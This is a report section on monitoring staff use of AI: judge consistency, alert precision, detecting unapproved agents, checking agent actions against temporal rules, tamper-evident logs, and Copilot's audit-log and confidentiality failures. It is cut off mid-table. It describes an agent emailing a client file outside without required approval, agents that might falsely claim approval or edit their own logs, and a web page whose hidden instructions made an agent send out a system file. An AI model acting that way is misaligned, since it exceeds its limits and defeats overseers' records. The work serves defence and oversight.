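On average, repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons for them were far less consistent. Shergadwala measured how often a judge gave its most common reason for a verdict. For word limits, it did so only 19% of the time for performance reviews and 30% for career statements. A judge might pass a text as short enough in every run, but count 185 words in one and 192 in another. When the judge could point to a specific item, such as a project named in the review, the rate was usually above 90%. For questions of tone and style, it ranged from 35% to 83%.

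The low figures for style are less worrying than those for word counts. A judge may quote a different verb each time it calls a text "action-oriented", and each quote may be good evidence, but two different word counts for the same text can't both be right. Shergadwala measured only consistency, and a model can make the same mistake 90 times. Newer models may give more consistent reasons than the judges tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

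If an employee disputes a flag, the explanation stored with it may be poor evidence of why the monitor raised it. Running the check again could produce the same verdict with a different explanation. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify and keeping language models for questions of meaning. In staff monitoring, code could check whether the employee used an approved tool or a company account, and a model could judge whether the text described a confidential project.

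### Why most alerts can be false

A short formula gives a monitor's precision at any base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then out of *N* prompts:

- *N* × *b* break a rule, and the monitor flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them.
- *N* × (1 − *b*) are permitted, and the monitor wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of them.

Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels out *N* and leaves:

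precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose staff at a large firm send 100,000 prompts a day and 0.1% of the prompts break a rule. That makes 100 breaches and 99,900 permitted prompts. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the breaches. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 permitted prompts. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, so precision is about 8%.

Catching all 100 breaches would raise precision only to about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would leave about 10 false alerts and raise precision to 90%.

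The table applies the same arithmetic to two of the tested models, assuming that their error rates stayed the same on ordinary prompts.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Invented example, fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, tested by Park and colleagues | 96.5% | 3.0% | about 97 | about 3,000 | 3% |
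| gpt-oss-120B, tested by Cisneros-Velarde | 92% | 46% | about 92 | about 46,000 | 0.2% |

In Park and colleagues' test, about 95% of the alerts were correct, because the monitor should have stopped 40% of the prompts. If 0.1% of prompts were breaches, the same error rates would make only 3% of alerts correct. The figure for gpt-oss-120B is probably too pessimistic, since it comes from permitted requests chosen to look suspicious.

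To confirm a false positive rate of 0.01% or lower, an employer would need to test a monitor on around 30,000 permitted prompts and get no false alarms. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* permitted prompts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. Park and colleagues' final test had 559 permitted prompts, so even a perfect result would only have shown that the rate was probably below about 0.5%.

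### The cost of a second, human review

Human reviewers can filter out many of the false alerts, but at five minutes per alert, the 1,089 alerts in the first example would take about 91 hours a day, enough work for roughly 12 full-time reviewers. A false positive rate of 0.01% would reduce the number of alerts to 100, which one person could review in a little over eight hours.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real breaches and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. Of the original 1,089 alerts, they would confirm 81 real breaches and about 50 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 62%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%. An employer that disciplined staff in every confirmed case would make about 50 false accusations a day. The ten breaches that the monitor missed never reach a reviewer, so the employer needs another way to estimate how many there are.

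Review also reduces staff privacy, since someone at the firm in this example reads 999 permitted prompts every day. An on-screen warning avoids this, but with 8% precision most warnings would be wrong, and staff might soon learn to click past them.

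## Finding unapproved AI agents on staff computers

The tests in the previous section start with a recorded prompt. But staff can also set up their own AI agents, which would not appear in even a complete log of the approved tools. Suppose an analyst at the account manager's firm writes a forty-line Python script that sends a list of contract files to a language model, asks how to sort them, and runs the commands that come back. The script has no installer or product name, yet it can read, move or delete any file that the analyst can.

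*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, an open-source program intended to find unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. Canale and Soulis built the program and tested it on a single workstation.

### Agents that are not products

An unapproved agent can be a Python script that an employee runs on a laptop. A network gateway can record that the laptop connected to a model provider, but not which program opened the connection. If an approved application uses the same provider, the gateway may not be able to tell its traffic from the script's. A software inventory, the list of installed products that security software keeps, would show only that the laptop has Python.

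Microsoft's security software looks for known products. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that the software would find AI agents on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and read and write files. Microsoft now lists more than 20 supported agents and extensions, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT's desktop application. For each agent it finds, the software records the user, the device and the date of first detection but, according to Microsoft, raises no alert. The analyst's script is not a product, so it would not be on the list.

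### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, for example when a word processor starts running commands. An agent's behaviour is also recognisable, because it holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. But ordinary programs do similar things. npm, a tool developers use to install ready-made code, downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts. An agent's commands don't usually look malicious either, since they mostly carry out what its user asked for. They also can't show whether the agent is approved, which is what the employer wants to know.

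Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a running program *p* into behaviour and identity. Behaviour, *β*(*p*), covers the other programs *p* starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Identity, *ι*(*p*), covers names, such as those of the software and the remote services *p* contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*).

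In one of the paper's examples, a Python script contacts Anthropic's servers every five seconds and sends commands to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A second script is identical except for the web address. It contacts PyPI, a public library of Python code, so no AI is involved.

A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for an agent and for a non-agent program that behaves identically. It either flags both, which is a false alarm for the second program, or flags neither and misses the agent. Canale and Soulis accept that this is trivially true. It matters in practice because developers run build tools and automation scripts all day, and these behave almost the same as agents.

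The argument doesn't rule out detectors that use finer details of behaviour. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated seven AI browsing agents from people on a test website. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recognised 50 known agents from the timing and volume of their encrypted traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. The first study compared agents with people and the second compared agents with one another, so neither shows that a detector could tell an agent from an ordinary script.

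Traffic analysis also reveals a lot about the user. In a test with 49 volunteers, the top three guesses based only on the pattern of agents each person used included their type of occupation 69% of the time.

### Tying behaviour to a known AI service

Agent Detector uses fixed rules, not an AI model. It runs every hour, takes about 0.15 seconds, and collects four kinds of evidence:

- which programs are running, what they have started, and which remote services they are connected to
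- settings that direct a program to a model, and lists of MCP servers (small programs that give an agent access to tools or data)
- installed applications, packages and extensions
- Windows' own records of which programs ran recently

The detector identifies remote AI services by comparing the computer's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries. Anthropic reserves a range of internet addresses for its service, so a connection to that range is strong evidence that the computer is using it. Many other providers share addresses with unrelated websites, so for those the detector has to check Windows' temporary list of web names the computer recently looked up.

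If the analyst's script is connected to a listed service, the detector checks whether the script has started a shell or another program that runs code. If it has, the detector reports a probable agent. A connection alone shows only that a program uses a model, which is also true of a simple chat program. Starting a shell counts as evidence only if something else, such as the connection, has tied the script to a model, so the rule does not flag the twin, which has no such tie.

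Installed software and execution history help mainly to detect commercial products. On the test computer, Claude Code left a running process, a connection, an editor extension, configuration folders and a dated project history. A home-made script left only a connection and a shell, which gave the detector much less evidence.

The catalogue also describes 39 known tools, but it goes out of date quickly. For example, another GitHub product started using the same folder as GitHub's command-line agent, so an earlier version of the catalogue reported leftovers of the agent on a computer that did not have it.

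### Why it reads no content

Agent Detector does not read prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It checks when a history folder last changed without opening the files inside. If a program holds a password for an AI service, the detector records that the password exists but not its value. To find settings like this, it briefly reads part of some programs' memory, so privacy depends partly on the detector discarding what it does not need.

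*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that captures an agent's prompts and answers in decrypted form, links them to the commands that follow, and has a second language model judge the whole sequence. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send out a system file, and the monitor identified the attack. Agent Detector could not have done so, because it only establishes that an agent is present. An employer that only wants to know which agents its staff use does not need the additional monitoring.

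Even when the records leave out content, hourly findings add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent, so data protection law still applies.

### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents. Most ran harmless commands and contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, which the service rejected. The test also included three AI components, meaning AI software that is not an agent by itself, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. There were also nine harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary development jobs, and a script that had inherited a setting pointing to an AI service.

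The paper compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The first looked for the program names of known AI tools. The second, a narrow behavioural rule, flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third, a broad behavioural rule, flagged any program that met both conditions. The table shows what each method flagged in at least three of five runs with an ordinary user's permissions.

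| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless workloads flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged every twin, as expected, and also flagged npm. Outside the staged test, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code on the same computer but also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders.

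Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results. One version had flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next had missed all four agents whose providers share addresses with other websites. Those five cases show that the corrections worked, but not how well the detector would handle something new.

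The test was also very small. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule of thumb, a method that raises no false alarms on nine harmless workloads could still have a false positive rate of about a third. Even that assumes the nine are typical of what staff run, but the researchers chose them to probe particular weaknesses. The test therefore cannot give an error rate for an office or reliably rank the methods. It does show that simple behavioural rules fail on twins, and that knowing which remote service a program uses can distinguish it from one that otherwise behaves identically.

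### An agent that comes and goes

Most of the synthetic agents were easy to catch because they kept a connection and a shell open throughout, and the detector scanned them within seconds of their starting. Real agents often pause, so Canale and Soulis ran one agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes. The detector found it in 15 scans, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

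Repeated scans would help if an agent worked all day. If each of eight hourly scans had an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.62⁸, or about 98%. An agent active during only one scan would still have a 38% chance of being found. Both figures assume that real agents pause like this synthetic one, which nobody has measured.

Detection is harder still when a provider shares its addresses with other websites, because the detector then needs the name the computer looked up, and Windows keeps that name for only a few minutes. In a separate six-minute experiment with such providers, the detector linked connections to the right AI service in 168 of 288 scans, but in none of the scans after the first five minutes. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that had kept one connection open for more than five minutes.

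The detector can miss agents that run only briefly, use services missing from its catalogue, or run where it has no access, such as in the cloud or on personal devices. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a community bank employee who used a personal device and account to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. Software on the bank's laptops could not have detected this. Canale and Soulis designed their detector for well-meaning staff and do not expect it to stop someone determined to hide an agent.

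A finding can also overstate use. The detector reported two background services as active, although they run whether or not anyone opens their applications. An employer that treated "active" as proof of use could accuse someone of using software they had only installed.

### Telling the employee instead of blocking the agent

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool with at least medium confidence, it opens a window on the employee's screen. The window lists the detected tools, marks each as approved or not, and links to the employer's AI policy. The employee must tick a box to confirm that they have read the policy, and Agent Detector logs the confirmation. The window reappears at every scan for as long as the unapproved tool is on the computer.

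Canale and Soulis give three reasons for not blocking unapproved agents. Blocking may push staff towards personal devices, and many staff already say in surveys that they hide their AI use. Most people who run an unapproved agent mean no harm and may not know that a policy exists. Employers also have other software that can block programs or websites. Microsoft, by contrast, lets administrators block OpenClaw on managed Windows devices. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, its scans for local agents run silently.

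The evidence that bans backfire is weaker than it may seem. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, cites several works arguing that restrictive rules encourage informal use. Canale and Soulis cite Bello and Hastings, in whose model prohibition leaves risk nearly unchanged. But that model defines prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls and calculates risk from the number of technical controls in place, so the result follows from the set-up and is little evidence about bans enforced by software. The interviews with blind and low-vision professionals are more direct evidence, but only three participants had turned to a personal laptop.

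No one has shown that the notice works, either. The test involved no employees, so it could not measure whether people stop using an agent, ask for approval or just tick the box. False alarms would also be a problem here. If a firm scanned 1,000 laptops eight times a day and 1% of scans led to a wrong notice, staff would get 80 wrong notices a day. Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent trial to measure false alarms, so even this design may begin by watching staff without showing them a notice.

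### A model of how shadow AI could grow

An unapproved agent may also leave other tools behind, such as scripts, automations and MCP servers. Some of these may call a model themselves and create more tools. Canale and Soulis argue that this could make shadow AI grow much faster than older kinds of unapproved software, which staff had to find and install one at a time.

Their model tracks *X*, the number of unapproved tools in an organisation. Each month, the organisation retires a share *δ* of them, either because it finds them or because staff abandon them. *A* employees use unapproved agents, and each creates *ρ* new tools. A share *φ* of the existing tools are agentic, and each of those creates *σ* more. So:

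*X* next month = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X* this month + *ρA*

If *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the number eventually levels off. If *σφ* is larger, it grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

In one of the paper's examples, *σφ* is 0.10 and *δ* is 0.05, so the existing stock of tools grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even if staff add none. Raising *δ* to 0.15 stops the stock from growing without limit. But if every employee uses an agent and creates half a tool a month, the number still settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten tools per employee, which is ten times the level in the paper's example without agents.

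Canale and Soulis chose the model's values to show how the equation behaves, and they do not claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. They know of no measurement of *σ*, on which the exponential growth depends. They cite the security company Snyk, which found MCP servers in about half of nearly 10,000 developer environments. This shows that such tools are common among developers, but not that they reproduce. Staff may also run many agent-written scripts once and forget them, which would keep *δ* high without any detector.

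If the model is roughly right, an employer needs to slow the creation of unapproved tools as well as find the existing ones so it can deliberately retire them. Approved alternatives would reduce *A*, and tighter limits on what agents may do on a laptop would reduce *ρ* and *σ*.

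## Checking the actions of AI agents against written rules

An employer may know that an agent is running without knowing whether it has broken a rule. Suppose the account manager's firm has approved an agent that can read files and send email, and she asks it to prepare for a contract renewal. The agent opens the client's contract, writes a summary and emails it to an outside consultant. Her prompt was harmless, and the firm allows agents to open contracts and send email. But once an agent has opened a client file, the firm requires a manager's approval before the agent sends anything outside. A monitor that checks each prompt separately would miss this breach, because it lies in the order of the agent's actions.

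### What the audit trail must hold

To check such a rule, the employer needs an audit trail that records, for each action:

- the person the agent was working for
- the agent itself, including its version
- the instruction that started the task
- the tool call and its details, such as an email's recipient
- the data that the agent read or sent
- any approval, with who gave it and for what
- the time

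Logs need separate entries for the person and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's action as if the user had carried it out, and recommends a credential that identifies both. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would also record the agent's permissions and the relevant policy, but keep the record small enough to protect privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for much more detail, including the plans an agent considered and rejected. Such a detailed record would also reveal a lot about the employee.

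One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the audit trail shows that the agent sent an email but omits the recipient, nobody can tell whether the message left the firm. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a checker should then report the rule as "undecidable" instead of guessing.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded agent runs from two security tests. Each rule required approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in one test and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in the other. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The harmless runs came from a test whose records contained no approvals, so the rule requiring approval before a payment flagged every payment. On that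 test's banking tasks, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

### How TRAC turns a rule into a program

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). TRAC reads only an agent's inputs and outputs, so an employer can use it on a commercial model without seeing the model's internal workings. TRAC can check a stored log or monitor an agent as the agent works.

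Someone first writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. The firm's rule becomes:

□(*open* → (¬*send* W *approve*))

Here □ means "always", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". W is a weak form of "until". The agent must not send anything outside until a manager approves, and must never do so if no manager approves. The ordinary "until" in LTL would also require that approval eventually come, so an agent that opened a file and sent nothing would still not satisfy the rule until a manager approved.

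At each step, a labeller, which can be ordinary code or a language model, decides which of the three facts (*open*, *send* and *approve*) are true. TRAC then rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the trail must still satisfy, a technique called progression. If no possible continuation of the trail could satisfy the rewritten rule, the agent has broken the original rule.

### Six events

The table shows an invented trail for the renewal task. The base version of TRAC looks for the first breach, while a second version, TRAC with Reset, starts again after each breach.

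| Event | Action | True fact | Base version | TRAC with Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10:00 | Agent opens the client's contract | *open* | No breach yet | No breach yet |
| 2, 10:01 | Agent saves a summary on the firm's drive | none | No breach yet | No breach yet |
| 3, 10:02 | Agent emails the summary to an outside consultant | *send* | **Violated** | **Violated**, then resets |
| 4, 10:03 | Agent emails it to a second consultant | *send* | Still violated | No breach yet |
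| 5, 10:20 | Manager approves | *approve* | Still violated | No breach yet |
| 6, 10:21 | Agent emails the client | *send* | Still violated | No breach yet |

Before event 1, TRAC holds only the original rule. Opening the contract adds a duty, so what remains is:

(¬*send* W *approve*) ∧ □(*open* → (¬*send* W *approve*))

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first half of the formula is the wait for approval that has just begun, and the second half keeps the rule in force for any file the agent opens later. Event 2 does not change the formula. At event 3, *send* is true and *approve* is not, which makes the first half false and so the whole formula false. The approval at event 5 cannot reverse this. TRAC reports the breach and gives events 1 and 3 as evidence because only those events changed the formula.

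The base version cannot count further breaches, because its verdict never changes after event 3. TRAC with Reset can, but it misses event 4 because restoring the original rule erases the record that the agent has already opened a client file. The firm could fix this by having the labeller treat "has opened a client file" and "has approval" as lasting states instead of single events. TRAC with Reset would then flag event 4 and still allow event 6.

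The formula also does not tie an approval to a particular client. If the manager had approved an email about another client's contract, event 6 would still pass unless the labeller checked which client the approval covered. Kekatos and colleagues use a richer logic that can match an approval to a specific object and set time limits, such as requiring consent within the past 24 hours.

An auditor may also want to know a trail's status when it ended. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a current violation, which later events could still put right, from a permanent one. If the firm had used the ordinary "until", a trail that stopped after event 2 would be in current violation because the approval was still missing. After event 3, the violation would be permanent.

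### Predicting a breach

A third version of TRAC tries to act before the breach. It generates several possible continuations of the agent's work, checks each against the rule, and uses the share that contain a breach as its estimate of the risk. If three of five continuations after event 2 included an unapproved email to an outsider, the estimated risk would be 60%. When the risk passes a threshold that the employer sets, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

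- It adds a reminder of the rule to the agent's prompt.
- It generates several possible next actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted breaches.
- It passes the next step to a model told only to follow the rules.

These interventions make a breach less likely, but none of them guarantees that the agent will wait for the manager.

### What the experiments found

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game, and doing simple science experiments. None involved office work, but some of the rules were similar in form to office rules. For instance, an agent had to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

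In the first experiment, language models acted as agents and produced logs of their actions. The researchers then tested TRAC with Reset, using a language model as the labeller, against three ways of asking a model, the judge, to find the breaches directly. In the first, the judge got the log and the rules. The second added some worked examples, and the third also added a correct list of the facts that were true at each step. Six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, took turns as labeller and judge.

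TRAC consistently had the highest F1 scores over 40 runs, though the paper shows these scores only in charts. Even with a small model as labeller, it did better than the largest models as judges. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble keeping track of the order of events. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. That is reasonable for testing the judges, but the experiment could not reveal whether someone had translated a rule wrongly into logic.

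A second experiment used artificial logs to find out when models make mistakes. Each model had to say whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances, up to 1,000 steps, they did little better than guessing. The strongest models applied this simple rule well but were less accurate on a complicated one with many alternative sequences.

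The last experiment tested the interventions, with TRAC looking three steps ahead. The agents received the rules at every step and still broke some of them. For every combination of model and setting, at least one intervention reduced breaches without a significant loss in task performance. But the researchers avoided models so capable that they would rarely break the rules, so the benefit may be smaller for the best current agents.

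### What the proof covers

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdict of "violated" is always right if the labeller is perfect. In the tests, language models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the science setting and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the truck setting, where the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Small error rates add up over a trail. Six events with three facts each need 18 labels. If each label has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 18 are right is 0.98¹⁸, or about 70%. Some wrong labels wouldn't change the verdict, but a wrong *approve* before event 3 would hide the breach.

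Shergadwala advises using ordinary code for anything it can verify, which would remove much of this risk. Code can check whether the agent opened a file in a client folder, whether a recipient's address is outside the firm, and whether the approval system holds an entry. If the rule banned only sending *client data* outside, a model would have to judge which messages contained it, and the model's errors would lead to errors in the check. The firm's rule avoids this by banning all outside messages until approval, but it would also stop the agent from sending a consultant directions to the office.

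### Blocking the call instead of reporting it

Some systems check each tool call before it runs and block those that would break a rule. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested one on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with rules such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models also completed more tasks. The 100% figures measure compliance with the rules as the researchers had encoded them.

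Encoding the rules can introduce mistakes. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from a written policy. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate the user. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

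With the corrected rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The system bases its decisions on tool results and what the user writes, and ignores the agent's own claims. This matters for the approval rule because an agent could wrongly state that a manager had agreed. In a separate test on banking tasks without any attack, blocking reduced the agent's success rate from 79.2% to 70.8%.

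### Whose breach was it?

The trail shows that the agent emailed the consultant, but not whether the account manager is to blame. If she had written "send the summary to our consultant now", the email would have been her decision, but she asked only for help preparing for the renewal. The agent may have found the consultant's address in an old message and sent the email on its own initiative, or it may have followed an instruction that someone had hidden in the contract.

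The trail of this task can only partly establish whether she could have foreseen the email, because it would not include what her training covered or whether the agent had contacted outsiders before. Only a minute passed between the summary and the first email, so whether she could have stopped it depends on how the software was designed. The trail would need to show whether the agent displayed the message and waited for her to confirm it. Even a recorded click would be weak evidence if the agent asked for confirmation dozens of times a day.

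It gets harder to tell who is responsible for an action when agents pass work to one another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to another, which uses an add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records only the second agent, so an investigator cannot tell where the request came from. An employer that finds a breach in such a log has good reason to ask the employee about it, but not yet to discipline her.

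### Giving agents a risk score

Purview's Risky Agents template, which is on by default, extends insider-risk scoring to agents. According to Microsoft, it looks for:

- risky prompts
- answers that contain sensitive information
- access to sensitive files or risky websites
- files shared with people outside the organisation
- more activity than is usual for that agent

According to Microsoft's notice of the change, alerts about agents appear separately from those about users, and an employer can delete the automatic policy. An employer can also add individual agents to a policy the same way it adds employees. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* warns that an agent outside these policies produces no risk signal, even if it leaks data.

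The score measures something different from TRAC. None of the listed signals depends on whether a manager approved an action, so sharing a file would count the same before and after approval. Agents and users are also not fully separated, because Microsoft's template for employees, Risky AI usage, covers sensitive answers from agents too. A single answer could apparently raise both the agent's score and the employee's.

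### What a hash chain reveals

All of these checks assume that nobody has altered the trail. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry carries the fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(content of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

*H* is the hash function. If someone moves the manager's approval to before event 3, so that the first email looks compliant, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. Deleting event 4 would also break the chain.

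But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every later fingerprint, and cutting off the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. To detect either kind of tampering, the firm can keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the log's administrators cannot change it. It can also add digital signatures, which Nian and colleagues rank as the strongest protection because an outsider can verify them. They cite a system that checks every tool call and writes signed, chained records, typically delaying each call by 8.3 milliseconds. An agent with its user's permissions may also be able to edit its own records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

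Some of Copilot's actions were never logged, and a hash chain cannot reveal such omissions. To support a claim that a log contains every external action, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for comparing the log with an independent record that every such action must reach. For email, the firm's mail server could provide that record. A message on the server with no matching log entry would expose a gap in the log, and a log entry with no matching message would also need explaining.

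## When Copilot's audit records and confidentiality blocks failed

In 2025, it emerged that Microsoft's Copilot had been leaving some of the files it used out of its audit entries. A hash chain could not have revealed the omission. In early 2026, a separate fault let Copilot summarise confidential emails that employers had set it to skip. Both failures could happen even when the employer's settings were correct.

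### Files missing from the audit log

According to Microsoft, a Copilot audit entry should name each file and give its sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential") and details of any policy that blocked Copilot from using it.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that some Copilot audit log entries did not list the file Copilot had used. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that he was generating log entries to test a feature the company was developing. He found that an employee could cause the omission on purpose but it also happened by accident, so an organisation whose staff were all honest could still have gaps in its log.

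Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish his findings on 18 August. It rated the flaw "important", which is less serious than "critical". By Korman's account, Microsoft said on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to notify customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, which would have listed the flaw in the public catalogue that security teams follow. Korman accepts that this was consistent with Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

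Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had already shown the problem at a conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, so some logs may have been incomplete for a year. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, tried to reproduce the flaw after the fix and reports in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the new entry listed the files correctly.

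### Investigations that the gap could mislead

Suppose a competitor gets hold of the client contract from the earlier examples. An investigator searches the log for everyone who opened it that month and finds three names. A fourth employee had Copilot summarise it, but the contract is missing from that log entry. The investigator overlooks the fourth employee and probably examines the other three more closely than they deserve.

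When an employee accesses a file through Copilot, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction and does not log the employee opening the file. Korman considers this sensible, but it means that if the Copilot entry omits the file, the ordinary file-access records do not show the access either.

Korman gives two other examples. An employee who is leaving to start a competing business could collect information through Copilot without the usual trail of opened files. An organisation that holds medical data may have to show exactly who had access to it, and could give a regulator an incomplete list in good faith. Redmond cites the law firm Redgrave, which warns that the other side in a lawsuit may demand any file that Copilot consulted. An employer working from an incomplete log would not know which files to hand over.

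During this period, an audit entry that listed a file was still good evidence that Copilot had used it, but a missing entry was much weaker evidence that it hadn't. This matters because a missing entry is usually what clears someone of suspicion.

An investigator could also check the prompts and answers stored in the employee's mailbox. If the mailbox holds a summary of the contract but the audit entry doesn't list the contract, the log is incomplete. This check works only while the text still exists. NHSmail's *M365 Copilot Admin FAQs*, written for the UK health service's email system, gives a default retention period of 180 days. If an organisation with that limit had started checking when Korman published, it could have gone back only to February 2025.

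### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised

The second failure involved a data loss prevention (DLP) rule meant to stop Copilot from processing emails and files with certain sensitivity labels. Microsoft says that a blocked item may still appear among an answer's sources, but that Copilot does not use its content. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was processing emails with these labels in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rule.

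Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. The Stack, which saw the alerts, reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. The patch was still reaching the remaining customers on 19 February.

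The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" but did not mention that Copilot was bypassing a security rule. Few people noticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported the fault about two weeks later. By 20 February, the fix had reached most affected customers, according to TechInformed, but Microsoft had not disclosed when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

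### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft said in a statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is a good answer to the fear that staff could read one another's email, since the user had written the messages involved. McMahon's BBC News report, *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, adds that the NHS, which had shared the advisory with its staff, said the fault had not exposed patient information.

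But the rule was meant to control what Copilot processed, even when the user was allowed to read the email. Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls Microsoft's reply "beside the point" for this reason. He has an interest here, as an executive at Kiteworks, which sells separate controls for AI, but the objection is sound. Suppose the account manager's firm has promised a client that no AI will process its correspondence, and has labelled the emails accordingly. If she asks Copilot to summarise her week and it uses a labelled email she sent to the client, the firm has broken its promise, even though nobody has learned anything they shouldn't know.

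Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". Copilot was not applying those policies to those two folders, so the statement can only mean that the settings were unchanged.

Redmond takes a more moderate view. He thinks messages in the Drafts folder matter less because nobody else has received them, but adds that "a policy is a policy". *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations*, a later article from the same site, says that some critics exaggerated and that Microsoft fixed the bug promptly once it had acknowledged it.

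### Why the dashboard looks the same

A compliance dashboard typically shows which rules are on and how many alerts they have raised, but the software can fail to apply a rule that is on. The table shows three invented situations.

| What happened | Rule | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
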